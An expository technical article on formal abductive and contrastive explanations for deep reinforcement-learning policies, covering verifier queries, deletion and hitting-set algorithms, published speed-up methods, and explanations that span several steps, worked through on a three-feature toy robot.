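# Formal abductive explanations for deep reinforcement-learning policies over one or several steps

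## Policies, verifiers and sufficient features

A formal abductive explanation of a neural network's action is a set of the network's inputs whose values were enough to determine that action. A solver has proved that if those inputs keep their values, the network will choose the same action whatever values the other inputs take. Researchers first developed these explanations for classifiers, which assign inputs such as loan applications or images to one of several classes. Since 2023, they have extended them to reinforcement learning, where a network chooses a sequence of actions and each action helps determine the network's next input.

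### A policy as a function

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward, and training favours actions that earn more reward in the long run. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, treats a state as a list of features, each with its own domain of possible values. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network that takes those features as inputs. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, trained such policies for TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. The state has nine features, which include laser range readings and the distance and angle to a target,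 and the actions are left, right and forward.

Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. Hidden layers then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities with a final softmax operation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) omits softmax from its encoding because softmax never changes which score is highest.

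An explanation can be proved only if the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. If an agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the explanation therefore concerns the highest-scoring action. Ties also need a fixed rule. In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023) often encountered ties in a task where a robot carries balls between rooms. Their policy gave equal scores to picking up different balls in a room, so they had to add a tie-breaking order to the solver's constraints.

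A robot small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1. The score for going is ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1) and the score for stopping is always 0.5, so the robot goes if the ReLU exceeds 0.5 and otherwise stops. It has eight possible states:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1 | Score for going | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
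| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | stop |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stop |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stop |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | go |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | go |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | go |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | go |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | go |

Suppose the robot is in state (1,1,1) and goes. Which of its three readings account for that?

### What a verifier answers

Unlike a set of eight states, TurtleBot's states cannot be listed in a table, because a distance or an angle can take any value in a range. Such policies call for a verifier, which is a solver for queries of the form ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its output. The verifier searches for an input x that satisfies P and whose output N(x) satisfies Q. If such an input exists, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) and the input. If none exists, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which amounts to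 a proof that N(x) fails Q for every input x that satisfies P, even if there are infinitely many such inputs.

Most people run these queries to check safety. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. P covers all sensor readings within a small noise margin of that situation, and the query checks whether any of them makes "forward" the highest-scoring action. A SAT answer provides a concrete reading on which the robot would drive at the obstacle.

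Verifiers can answer such questions because a ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs, and each ReLU has only two modes. It outputs 0 if its input z is at most zero, and z otherwise. Once each ReLU's mode is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and linear programming can decide whether they have a solution. Checking every combination of modes would mean 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Practical tools therefore compute bounds on each z first, which often rules out one of the modes, and split into cases only where both remain possible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an early solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs and reports tests on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, Marabou, which Bassan and colleagues used to compute their explanations.

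Even with good bounds, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Some verifiers save time by computing only bounds on the outputs, but Marzari and colleagues warn that these bounds may be too coarse to confirm or refute the property. Unlike an UNSAT answer, an inconclusive one proves nothing about the action.

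### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

Write F for the set of all features, s for the observed state and a for the action the policy takes in s. With N(x) now standing for the action the network selects in state x, a subset E of F is a *sufficient set* for a at s if

∀x: (x_i = s_i for every i in E) → N(x) = a,

where x ranges over all combinations of allowed feature values. Bassan and colleagues define an explanation this way. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, uses the same formula under the name "weak abductive explanation".

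To test a candidate E, let P fix each feature in E at its observed value and leave the others free within their domains, and let Q require an action other than a. A SAT answer comes with a state that agrees with s on E but produces a different action, so E is not sufficient. An UNSAT answer means that no such state exists, so E is sufficient. This covers all values of the free features, whereas random testing can fail to find an exception but can't prove that there is none. A sufficiency query fixes some readings and lets the rest vary over their entire range, unlike the safety query about the obstacle, in which every reading could vary slightly.

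For the robot at (1,1,1) with E = {x3}, fixing x3 at 1 makes the input of the ReLU x1 + x2 + 1, which lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is therefore in its positive mode, and the score for going is at least 1. The robot can stop only if that score is at most 0.5, so the verifier returns UNSAT and {x3} is sufficient. With E = {x1, x2}, the input is 1 + 2·x3, which is also at least 1, so the result is again UNSAT. With E = {x1}, the input is x2 + 2·x3, which is 0 when both free features are 0. The verifier returns SAT and the state (1,0,0), where the robot stops.

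These results depend on the domains. If the third sensor could also read −1, the state (1,1,−1) would give 1 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −1 and the robot would stop, so {x1, x2} would no longer be sufficient. Any report of a sufficient set must therefore include the allowed values.

Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, because the set of all features always meets it. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. Checking single removals is enough to rule out every proper subset, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. If a proper subset were sufficient, adding back all but one of the missing features would give a sufficient set that lacks only that feature.

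At (1,1,1) the robot has exactly two abductive explanations, {x3} and {x1, x2}. Removing any feature from either set allows a state where the robot stops: (0,0,0) if nothing is fixed, (1,0,0) if only x1 is fixed, and (0,1,0) if only x2 is fixed. Every other sufficient set contains x3 and at least one unnecessary feature. A *smallest explanation* is an abductive explanation with the fewest features, here {x3}. The literature usually calls any abductive explanation "minimal" and a smallest one "minimum", which is easy to misread. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a slightly larger network of three ReLUs that has the same two explanations at the same state.

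Each explanation is also a rule that applies beyond the state it came from. "If x3 is 1, go" applies in four of the eight states, and "if x1 and x2 are both 1, go" applies in two. Besides being easier to read, a shorter explanation is more useful because it fixes fewer features and so covers more states.

The set {x3} is sufficient for the robot to go, but x3 is not necessary. If x3 alone changes to 0, the score for going falls from 3 to 1, which is still above 0.5, because x1 and x2 suffice without it. Identifying the changes that would have stopped the robot requires another definition.

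### Contrastive sets, and how they determine the explanations

A *contrastive set* is a set of features whose change, with all others fixed, can change the action. Formally, C is contrastive for a at s if

∃x: (x_i = s_i for every i outside C) and N(x) ≠ a.

A contrastive set is minimal if it contains no smaller contrastive set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) connects abductive explanations with the question "why this outcome?" and contrastive explanations with "why not another?"

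At (1,1,1), changing a single feature does not change the robot's action. The states (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) score 2, 2 and 1, and the robot goes in all of them. Changing both x1 and x2 also fails, because x3 = 1 keeps the score at 1 or more. Changing x1 and x3 gives (0,1,0), and changing x2 and x3 gives (1,0,0). Both states score 0, so the minimal contrastive sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

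The two families determine each other, because each consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a family, and it is minimal if removing any member breaks this property. The minimal hitting sets of {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} are {x3}, because x3 lies in both, and {x1, x2}, which takes one feature from each. These are the two abductive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both {x3} and {x1, x2} must contain x3 and either x1 or x2, so the minimal hitting sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

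Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that this duality always holds, building on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults in systems. The two formulas show that a set C is contrastive exactly when the features outside C are *not* sufficient. If a set E shares no feature with some contrastive set C, then E lies within the features outside C. Those features are not sufficient together, so E is not sufficient either. Conversely, if E is not sufficient, then the features outside E form a contrastive set that E does not hit. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive set, and the abductive explanations are the minimal ones among them. The same argument with the two kinds of set exchanged proves the other half of the duality.

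It follows, as Marques-Silva states, that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive set. If the robot had a fourth sensor that the network multiplied by zero, that sensor would appear in no abductive explanation and no minimal contrastive set. It also follows that a feature belongs to *every* abductive explanation exactly when changing that feature alone can change the action. The robot at (1,1,1) has no such feature, which is consistent with its two explanations sharing no features. Someone who has a single explanation cannot tell from it whether a feature is indispensable, but can find out with one more query.

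### Where the idea comes from

The best-known explanation methods assign scores to features. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input, and SHAP divides the output among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory. An abductive explanation gives an unranked set of features and, unlike a high score, comes with a proof that their values guarantee the output.

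Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced the definition under the name "prime-implicant explanation", after a notion from Boolean logic. One example is a university admissions classifier with four yes/no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and good grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and that decision has three explanations, each sufficient for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and good grades. To find such sets, Shih and colleagues first compiled the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a graph whose paths run from feature to feature and end in a yes or a no. Such a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

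Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva wrote the network as a set of constraints instead of compiling it, and used a general-purpose solver to check one candidate set of features at a time for sufficiency. Their word "abductive" refers to abduction in logic, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation; here the hypotheses are the feature values and the observation is the output. Marques-Silva notes that the definition is equivalent to Shih and colleagues'. In the first experiments, on datasets with 9 to 32 features and networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, the explanations kept about 60% of the features on average. In 2026, Marques-Silva reported no observable improvement since those experiments in computing unrestricted explanations for neural networks, so the method is still limited to small networks with few inputs.

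Many reinforcement-learning policies for control are of that size, and in 2023 two groups independently extended the idea from single outputs to sequences of decisions. Bassan and colleagues studied navigation policies they had trained by reinforcement learning, using explanations that can fix features at any step of a run. Selvey and colleagues worked on learned policies for classical planning problems, where every action has a known and certain effect, and their explanations fix only features of the starting state.

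## Explaining a single action

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on which values the other features are allowed to take. Someone has to choose the allowed values before the computation starts, and this choice can change the answer completely.

### What the free features may do

The most demanding option is to let every free feature take any value in its domain. The robot's two explanations at (1,1,1), {x3} and {x1, x2}, meet this standard, so each holds whatever values the other readings take. Explanations of this kind must also hold for combinations of readings that never occur, which can make them longer than necessary.

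Work on image classifiers often allows much less. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, let each free feature move by at most a small amount ε from its observed value, because they think unlimited changes may be too coarse to be useful. To see the effect on the robot, suppose that its sensors can read any number between 0 and 1. At (1,1,1) the score for going is 3. If all three readings may drop by ε, the score can fall to 3 − 4ε. Fixing x1 alone or x2 alone limits the fall to 3 − 3ε, while fixing x3, or x1 and x2 together, limits it to 3 − 2ε. The robot goes as long as the score exceeds 0.5, so the explanations change with ε as follows:

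| Largest allowed change ε | Abductive explanations at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|
| less than 5/8 | the empty set |
| at least 5/8, less than 5/6 | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} |
| at least 5/6, up to 1 | {x3} and {x1, x2} |

An empty explanation means that the robot goes for every set of sensor readings in the ball. Wu and colleagues say that a meaningful explanation then needs a larger ε. In the middle row, x1 alone is enough to explain the action, yet the robot would stop if the other two sensors failed and both read 0. This explanation may therefore satisfy someone concerned about sensor noise, but not about sensor failure.

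Another option permits large changes but leaves out states that cannot occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write what they know about the inputs as a constraint φ and add it to the definition:

∀x: (x_i = s_i for every i in E) → (φ(x) → N(x) = a).

The verifier's query adds φ to the input condition P, so a counterexample must now agree with s on E, satisfy φ, and lead to a different action.

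Suppose that x1 = 1 always comes with x3 = 1, perhaps because x1 detects at short range what x3 detects from further away. This rules out (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). The only state with x1 = 1 in which the robot stops is (1,0,0), so {x1} alone becomes sufficient. The abductive explanations are now {x1} and {x3}, since x2 is no longer needed in {x1, x2}. The only remaining contrastive set is {x1, x3}, because {x2, x3} relied on (1,0,0).

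Yu and colleagues proved that after constraints are added, every old explanation contains a new one, and every new minimal contrastive set contains an old one. They tested the method on classifiers for tabular data, using rules extracted automatically from each dataset, such as "a husband is married". On a census dataset, the rules cut the average size of the smallest explanation for a neural network with binary weights from 7.51 features to 3.00, while the smallest contrastive sets grew from 1.40 features to 2.15. Across all datasets, the rules also cut the average time per explanation for such networks from 196 to 152 milliseconds.

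The shorter explanations are guaranteed only for inputs that satisfy the rules. The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted held for about 99% of unseen data on average, so some real inputs break them. For the robot, a fault in the third sensor could produce the state (1,0,0), which the rule excludes, and {x1} would then fail to guarantee the action. Yu and colleagues therefore also remove rules one at a time to find which ones an explanation needs, so that a person can inspect them.

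Constraints also have a subtler drawback. A constrained explanation combines facts about the network with facts about which inputs can occur, so it can name a feature whose value counts against the network's output. In one of the paper's small examples, a classifier outputs "yes" if at least two of three features a, b and c equal 1. For the input (1,1,0), the only unconstrained explanation is {a, b}. But if c = 0 occurs only when a and b are both 1, then {c} is also an explanation, even though c = 0 counts against a "yes".

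Often nobody can write down the rules for which inputs are realistic, so a common substitute is a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows how this affects the problem's worst-case complexity when features are 0 or 1. For a linear classifier, finding the size of the smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the second model is a neural network. Σ₂ᴾ is a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP, and it fits problems of the form "is there a small set for which no counterexample exists?"

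For a deep policy, the theory is less discouraging. Finding the smallest explanation of a neural network is already Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and a neural judge leaves it there. The reason is that one can combine the policy and the judge into a single network that isn't unreasonably large, and then explain that network without a separate constraint. In practice the combined network still gives the verifier more to do, and complexity classes don't predict running times on particular policies. The more serious difficulty is probably the judge itself. Amir and colleagues note that recognising realistic inputs is often harder than the original classification task, and if the judge wrongly rejects a real state, the proof won't cover that state. (Constraints on which state may follow which only matter once an explanation covers several steps.)

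### Dropping features one at a time

Once the allowed values are settled, a short algorithm finds an abductive explanation. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through the features in some order. For each one, it asks the verifier whether the set would still be sufficient without that feature. If the answer is UNSAT, the algorithm drops the feature for good. If the answer is SAT, it keeps the feature and moves on. Here are two runs for the robot at (1,1,1), with 0/1 readings and no extra constraint:

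| Order | Feature tested | Features left fixed | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | UNSAT | drop x3 |
| | x1 | x2 | SAT: (0,1,0) | keep x1 |
| | x2 | x1 | SAT: (1,0,0) | keep x2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2, x3 | UNSAT | drop x1 |
| | x2 | x3 | UNSAT | drop x2 |
| | x3 | none | SAT: (0,0,0) | keep x3 |

The first order gives {x1, x2} and the second gives {x3}.

Each run needs exactly one query per feature, so TurtleBot's nine inputs take nine queries. The algorithm keeps a feature when a counterexample shows that the set fails without it. Later steps only free more features, so the counterexample still applies and the feature never needs a second test. Every feature left at the end is therefore necessary to the set.

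Each SAT answer also comes with a concrete state in which the policy acts differently. VeriX returns these states along with the explanation, one for each feature it keeps. They require no extra computation, and they show why each feature had to be kept.

The order matters because a feature is most likely to be dropped if it is tested early. The algorithm tests the first feature while all the others are still fixed, and keeps it only if changing that feature alone can change the action. When it tests the last feature, every feature it has dropped can vary too. In the first run, the algorithm could drop x3 early because x1 and x2 were still fixed and guaranteed the action. After that, it couldn't drop either of them.

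This procedure can produce any abductive explanation, depending on the order in which it tests the features. If the features outside a given explanation come first, the algorithm drops them all, since the explanation is sufficient without them, and then keeps the rest. Some ordering therefore yields a smallest explanation, but n features have n! orderings, and the output doesn't show whether the explanation found is a smallest one.

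A verifier may also run out of time before it gives an answer. The safe response is to treat a timeout as SAT and keep the feature. The final set is then still sufficient, but it may contain features that a more patient solver would have dropped, so it is no longer certain to be an abductive explanation. (Errors in the solver's answers are a separate problem.)

### Finding the smallest explanation

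One can guarantee the smallest explanation by using the duality between explanations and contrastive sets. Every sufficient set shares at least one element with every contrastive set, so a candidate that shares none with a known contrastive set can't be sufficient, and the verifier doesn't need to check it.

The method builds a collection of contrastive sets. In each round, it computes a smallest set of features H that hits every set in the collection, and uses the verifier to check whether H is sufficient. If the verifier returns SAT, the features in which the counterexample differs from s form a new contrastive set. H does not hit this set, because the query held the features in H fixed. The method adds the set to the collection, so the next H will be different. If the verifier returns UNSAT, H is a smallest explanation, because any sufficient set must hit every set in the collection and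 no set smaller than H does.

For the robot, the collection and H both start empty. With nothing fixed, the verifier might return (0,0,0), which changes all three features. Restoring x1 gives (1,0,0), where the robot still stops, but also restoring x2 or x3 makes it go. The first minimal contrastive set is therefore {x2, x3}. Both {x2} and {x3} hit it, and the method might try {x2} first. The verifier then returns (0,1,0), which adds {x1, x3} to the collection. Only x3 hits both sets by itself, and the query for {x3} returns UNSAT. If the method had tried {x3} before {x2}, it would have needed one fewer query.

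If the search stops early, the size of H is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, and the size of any explanation found by deletion is an upper bound. For example, if deletion has found an explanation with five features and H contains four, the smallest explanation has either four or five features.

The amount of computation required is hard to predict. The number of minimal contrastive sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues rejected the approach for images because it often fails to finish on large networks with many inputs. It has done better on tabular data. Yu and colleagues used algorithms based on the duality to list the 20 smallest explanations for each test input, including for small neural networks. They also proved that the duality still holds when background constraints apply.

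A state with nine features has only 2⁹ = 512 subsets of features, so testing them all would take at most 512 queries. Whether that is practical depends on how long each query takes.

For linear classifiers, *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) adapts an existing algorithm that finds a smallest explanation in little more time than it takes to sort the features. It works because freeing a feature can lower a linear score by at most a fixed amount, whatever the other features do. The robot has only one ReLU and is simple enough for the same reasoning. It stops only if its score of 3 falls by 2.5 or more. Freeing x1 or x2 can lower the score by 1 each, and freeing x3 can lower it by 2. If we free the features with the smallest effect first, we can free x1 and x2, which lower the score by at most 2 together, but not x3 as well. The smallest explanation is therefore {x3}.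 With several hidden ReLUs, the amount one feature can lower the score depends on the values of the others, so sorting no longer works. One of the fastest current methods for neural networks still uses a weaker form of it.

### Cutting the cost

Nearly all work on speeding up these computations concerns image classifiers, where an input has hundreds or thousands of pixels and a deletion run needs one query per pixel. The two broad ways to save time are to make fewer queries and to make each query easier to answer.

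Testing features in a good order can make the explanation smaller. VeriX estimates how sensitive the output is to each feature and tests the features with the least effect first, aiming to drop them early. For the robot, this means testing x1 and x2 before x3, which gives the smallest explanation. VeriX's successor, VeriX+, presented in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), ranks features using bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs when an input varies. These rankings can still produce a poor order, because two features may each matter little alone but a lot together.

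VeriX+ also tests features in batches, using a single query to free half of the remaining features. If the answer is UNSAT, the algorithm drops the whole half. Otherwise, it splits the half and tries again. In the order x1, x2, x3, one query with only x3 fixed would drop both x1 and x2. This binary search saves time but gives the same explanation as one-by-one deletion in the same order. A second search procedure, adapted from the older QuickXplain algorithm, can also give smaller explanations.

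*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two systems' orderings on a convolutional image classifier. With the VeriX+ ordering, the average explanation shrank from 283 to 247 features on one set of images and from 766 to 469 on another. Solver time also fell, from 974 to 577 seconds on the first set and from 1,925 to 915 seconds on the second.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object to ordering features because choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method frees large batches of features without a fixed order. It can't do this by testing features separately and combining the results, because the robot still goes if only x1 or only x3 varies, but may stop if both do.

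Instead, FAME uses the budget argument from linear classifiers. It computes a linear function that is guaranteed to lie above the difference between a rival action's score and the chosen action's score. FAME was built for classifiers, so its "actions" are classes. Each free feature can raise this bound by at most a fixed amount, and a batch is safe if the total stays within the budget. With two classes, sorting the features by how much they can raise the bound gives the largest batch that the bound can certify. With three or more, every rival has its own budget, and finding the largest batch becomes NP-hard. FAME then picks features greedily. At each step it chooses the one that uses up the smallest share of its tightest budget. In a single round, this was 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver and left on average fewer than nine extra features in the explanation.

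The bound becomes looser as more features vary. FAME therefore begins by assuming that only a limited number of features vary at once, frees a batch, and recomputes the bound with that batch free, repeating until it can free no more. The resulting set is guaranteed to be sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features because the bound was too loose to show that they could be freed. Proving that no feature can be removed requires a final pass of VeriX+ with an exact verifier.

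Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.05 and 0.01 respectively. The table shows the average number of features and the average time per explanation:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, not proved minimal | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
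| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The paper's headline speed-up of 25 times comes from the last row and applies to a set that FAME had not proved minimal. With the proof, the speed-up is about 1.3 times. The final pass left the average size on that network unchanged, so nearly all of the extra 131 seconds went into confirming that FAME's sets were already minimal. On the fully connected network for signs, FAME's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+, even after the final pass. FAME saves a lot of time when a sufficient set is enough, but much less on most of these networks when the set must be proved minimal.

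Another approach, from *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), shrinks the network by merging neurons that behave alike. It tracks the error this introduces, so the smaller network outputs a range for each score that always contains the original score. If the chosen class scores higher than every other class throughout these ranges, the candidate set is sufficient for the original network too.

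A failure on the reduced network is harder to interpret, since the merging may have caused it. The algorithm therefore runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original network's output also changes, the feature must stay in the explanation. If not, the algorithm refines the reduced network by splitting some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. In a small example from the paper, with one feature fixed, the reduced network gives the two classes overlapping ranges, 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. After one refinement the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, and this is enough to prove sufficiency.

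When run to completion, the method finds the same explanation as ordinary deletion that processes the features in the same order, but it finishes sooner. On three image benchmarks, the average time fell by 36% to 56%. For traffic signs it fell from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, which is still almost three hours per image. Under a time limit, the method produces smaller sets. After 10,000 seconds, the average set for a traffic sign had 231 features, compared with 502 for ordinary deletion. In the same experiments, Anchors, a popular method that relies on random sampling, took only about a second per image, but its sets were actually sufficient for no more than 25% of the images on any benchmark.

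Since the queries in a run are so similar, a solver might also reuse results from earlier ones. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability to the Marabou verifier. While splitting a query into cases, Marabou finds combinations of ReLU modes that no allowed input can produce. These combinations, called conflicts, remain impossible if the next query allows only a subset of the same inputs, so the solver can skip them. For the robot with x3 fixed at 1, the ReLU can't be in its zero mode. That remains true if x2 is also fixed, but it may not if x3 becomes free.

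Deletion tends to make reuse harder, because each success frees more features and so allows more inputs. Reuse is possible mainly after a failed batch, when the algorithm fixes some of the batch again and tests a smaller part. This limits the benefit for explanations. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced any reusable conflicts. For those 70, explanations at the time limit averaged 844.21 features with reuse and 848.52 without, a difference of about 0.5%. Reuse did not help for roughly the first 20 seconds, but after that it shrank the explanations somewhat faster.

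The paper's better-known figure, a speed-up of 1.9 times, comes from a different task, in which the verifier checked a safety certificate for a spacecraft controlled by reinforcement learning. The verifier repeatedly split hard input regions into smaller ones, which is ideal for reuse. This is the paper's only result that involves a controller, and the task did not include explaining the controller's actions.

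The traffic-sign experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the allowed values affect the size of an explanation. Elsaleh and colleagues let free pixels vary over their full range and got explanations of about 845 features, whereas the FAME experiments kept them within a tiny ball and got 320 to 340. The comparison isn't controlled, since the 70 images were unusual and timeouts left extra features in the explanations.

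These results are only indirect evidence about explaining policies. VeriX comes closest to control because its tests include a vision network for taxiing aircraft, but the other methods here have explanation results only for image classifiers. A policy with nine inputs needs just nine deletion queries, so batching them can save little when explaining a single action. Faster individual queries would help more, and so would a good query order, which takes almost no effort to try.

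### Regions of states instead of sets of features

A sufficient set describes a group of states in which the policy takes the same action, but the group must be defined by fixing some features and leaving the rest free. Two other exact methods for policies drop that restriction and describe regions of states directly.

In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) treat the policy as a black box and search the states around the observed one. Their method requires discrete features. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one unit in one numerical feature, or in the value of one unordered feature such as a colour. From the observed state, the search visits neighbours, then neighbours of neighbours, and continues only through states where the policy takes the same action. It returns the connected region of states that share this action and the closest states where the action changes.

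At (1,1,1) the search covers all five states in which the robot goes. The closest states where it stops are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), each two changes away, and the features that changed in each case form the two minimal contrastive sets. The explanation {x3} covers four of the region's states, and {x1, x2} adds the fifth, (1,1,0). If free features have their full range, the region always contains every state covered by any sufficient set for the observed state, because all of those states share the action and a path of single steps connects each of them to the observed state. The region can also contain states that no sufficient set covers, but it is a list of states, which may be much harder to read than two feature names.

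Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on reinforcement-learning policies, including one trained for Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. When the taxi was on the same square as the passenger, the fully trained policy picked the passenger up, and the region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained version of the policy drove north there, away from the passenger, and its region contained only that state. A small region was appropriate for the pickup but a warning sign when the taxi had to drive south, so the size of a region can show how easily a decision changes but not whether it is right.

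The search needs no verifier and makes no assumptions about the network's structure. But it has to run the policy on every state in the region and along its edge, and it doesn't apply directly to continuous readings such as TurtleBot's distances. It also covers states that the agent could never reach, as a sufficient set does when free features can take any value in their range.

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, present a method for continuous inputs that requires access to the network's weights. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU changes its mode. For an observed state, they note the mode of each ReLU and write down the linear inequalities that keep it in that mode. They then add the inequalities that make the chosen action's score the highest, and use linear programming to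 remove any inequality that follows from the others. The remaining inequalities are the explanation for the action.

The robot's only ReLU is in its positive mode at (1,1,1), which requires x1 + x2 + 2·x3 > 1. The robot goes if x1 + x2 + 2·x3 > 1.5. The second inequality implies the first, so it is the whole explanation. In this case the rule covers every state in which the robot goes. It also allows all three readings to change at once, whereas a sufficient set fixes its features at their exact values. But because the rule mentions every feature, it doesn't show that x3 alone was enough.

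For a larger network, the rule covers only the part of the region in which all ReLUs keep their modes, and the policy may well take the same action just outside that part. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inequalities grows with the number of neurons and that each inequality may involve every input. For policies with few inputs, they suggest listing the region's corners instead, which give a range for each feature. Those ranges can mislead. For the robot with readings between 0 and 1, each feature takes every value from 0 to 1 somewhere in the region, so the three ranges together include (0,0,0), which is outside the region.

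To answer "why not the other action?", the method first checks whether the other action is possible without any ReLU changing mode. If it is not, the method switches ReLUs, first one at a time and then in larger combinations, until it finds a region where the other action can occur. The inequalities that separate the two regions form the answer. In the worst case the search tries 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs, although Woods and colleagues expect it to end much sooner in practice. The region that requires the fewest switches may not be the nearest in sensor readings, because a single ReLU may change mode only after a large change in the inputs. Woods and colleagues designed the method for control policies but report no experiments, so it is not yet known how long its rules become for a trained controller.

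## Stating what counts as an explanation of several steps

Each action an agent takes helps determine what it observes next. Explaining every action separately ignores this link and may list more features than necessary. Suppose the robot is in state (1,1,1) and goes, then is in state (1,0,1) and goes again. Suppose also that x3 keeps its value throughout a run, while x1 and x2 can take any values at the next step. At each step, x3 alone explains the action. Because x3 keeps its value, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, which is enough to explain both actions.

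A definition for several steps must therefore specify at which steps an explanation may fix features and which states may follow a given state. The two groups that addressed the problem in 2023 chose differently on both points.

### Features from any step of the run

Bassan and colleagues let an explanation use features from every state the agent visited. Take a recorded run with states s(1), …, s(k) and actions a(1), …, a(k). A candidate explanation is a list E = (E1, …, Ek), where Et contains the features fixed at step t and may be empty. Knowledge about the environment goes into a *transition relation* T, where T(s, a, s′) means that state s′ may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The list E is a sufficient set for the run if, for all states x(1), …, x(k),

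[T(x(t), N(x(t)), x(t+1)) for every t < k, and x(t)_j = s(t)_j for every t and every j in Et] → [N(x(t)) = a(t) for every t].

This is equation 4 in the paper. It covers every run of k states that the environment permits and that matches the recorded run on the fixed features, and it requires the policy to take the recorded actions in all of them. The relation T applies to the action N(x(t)) that the network takes in the altered state, not to the recorded action. If the agent turns off early in an alternative run, that run must therefore continue from where the turn leads. Abductive explanations are defined as before, and their size is the total number of features they contain over all steps.

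For the robot, T(s, a, s′) holds whenever s and s′ have the same third feature, whatever the action. Joining the single-step explanations gives ({x3}, {x3}), which is sufficient. But ({x3}, ∅), which fixes nothing at the second step, is also sufficient, because if x3 is 1 at the first step, it must also be 1 at the second under T, and the robot goes whenever x3 is 1. Bassan and colleagues use the same run and relation to illustrate their definition.

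Often an explanation must include features from later steps. Suppose the robot reads (1,1,0) at two consecutive steps and goes both times. Because x3 is 0, the robot goes only if x1 and x2 are both 1, and these may change between steps. Even with the whole first state fixed, the second state could be (0,1,0), where the robot stops. The only abductive explanation is ({x1, x2}, {x1, x2}).

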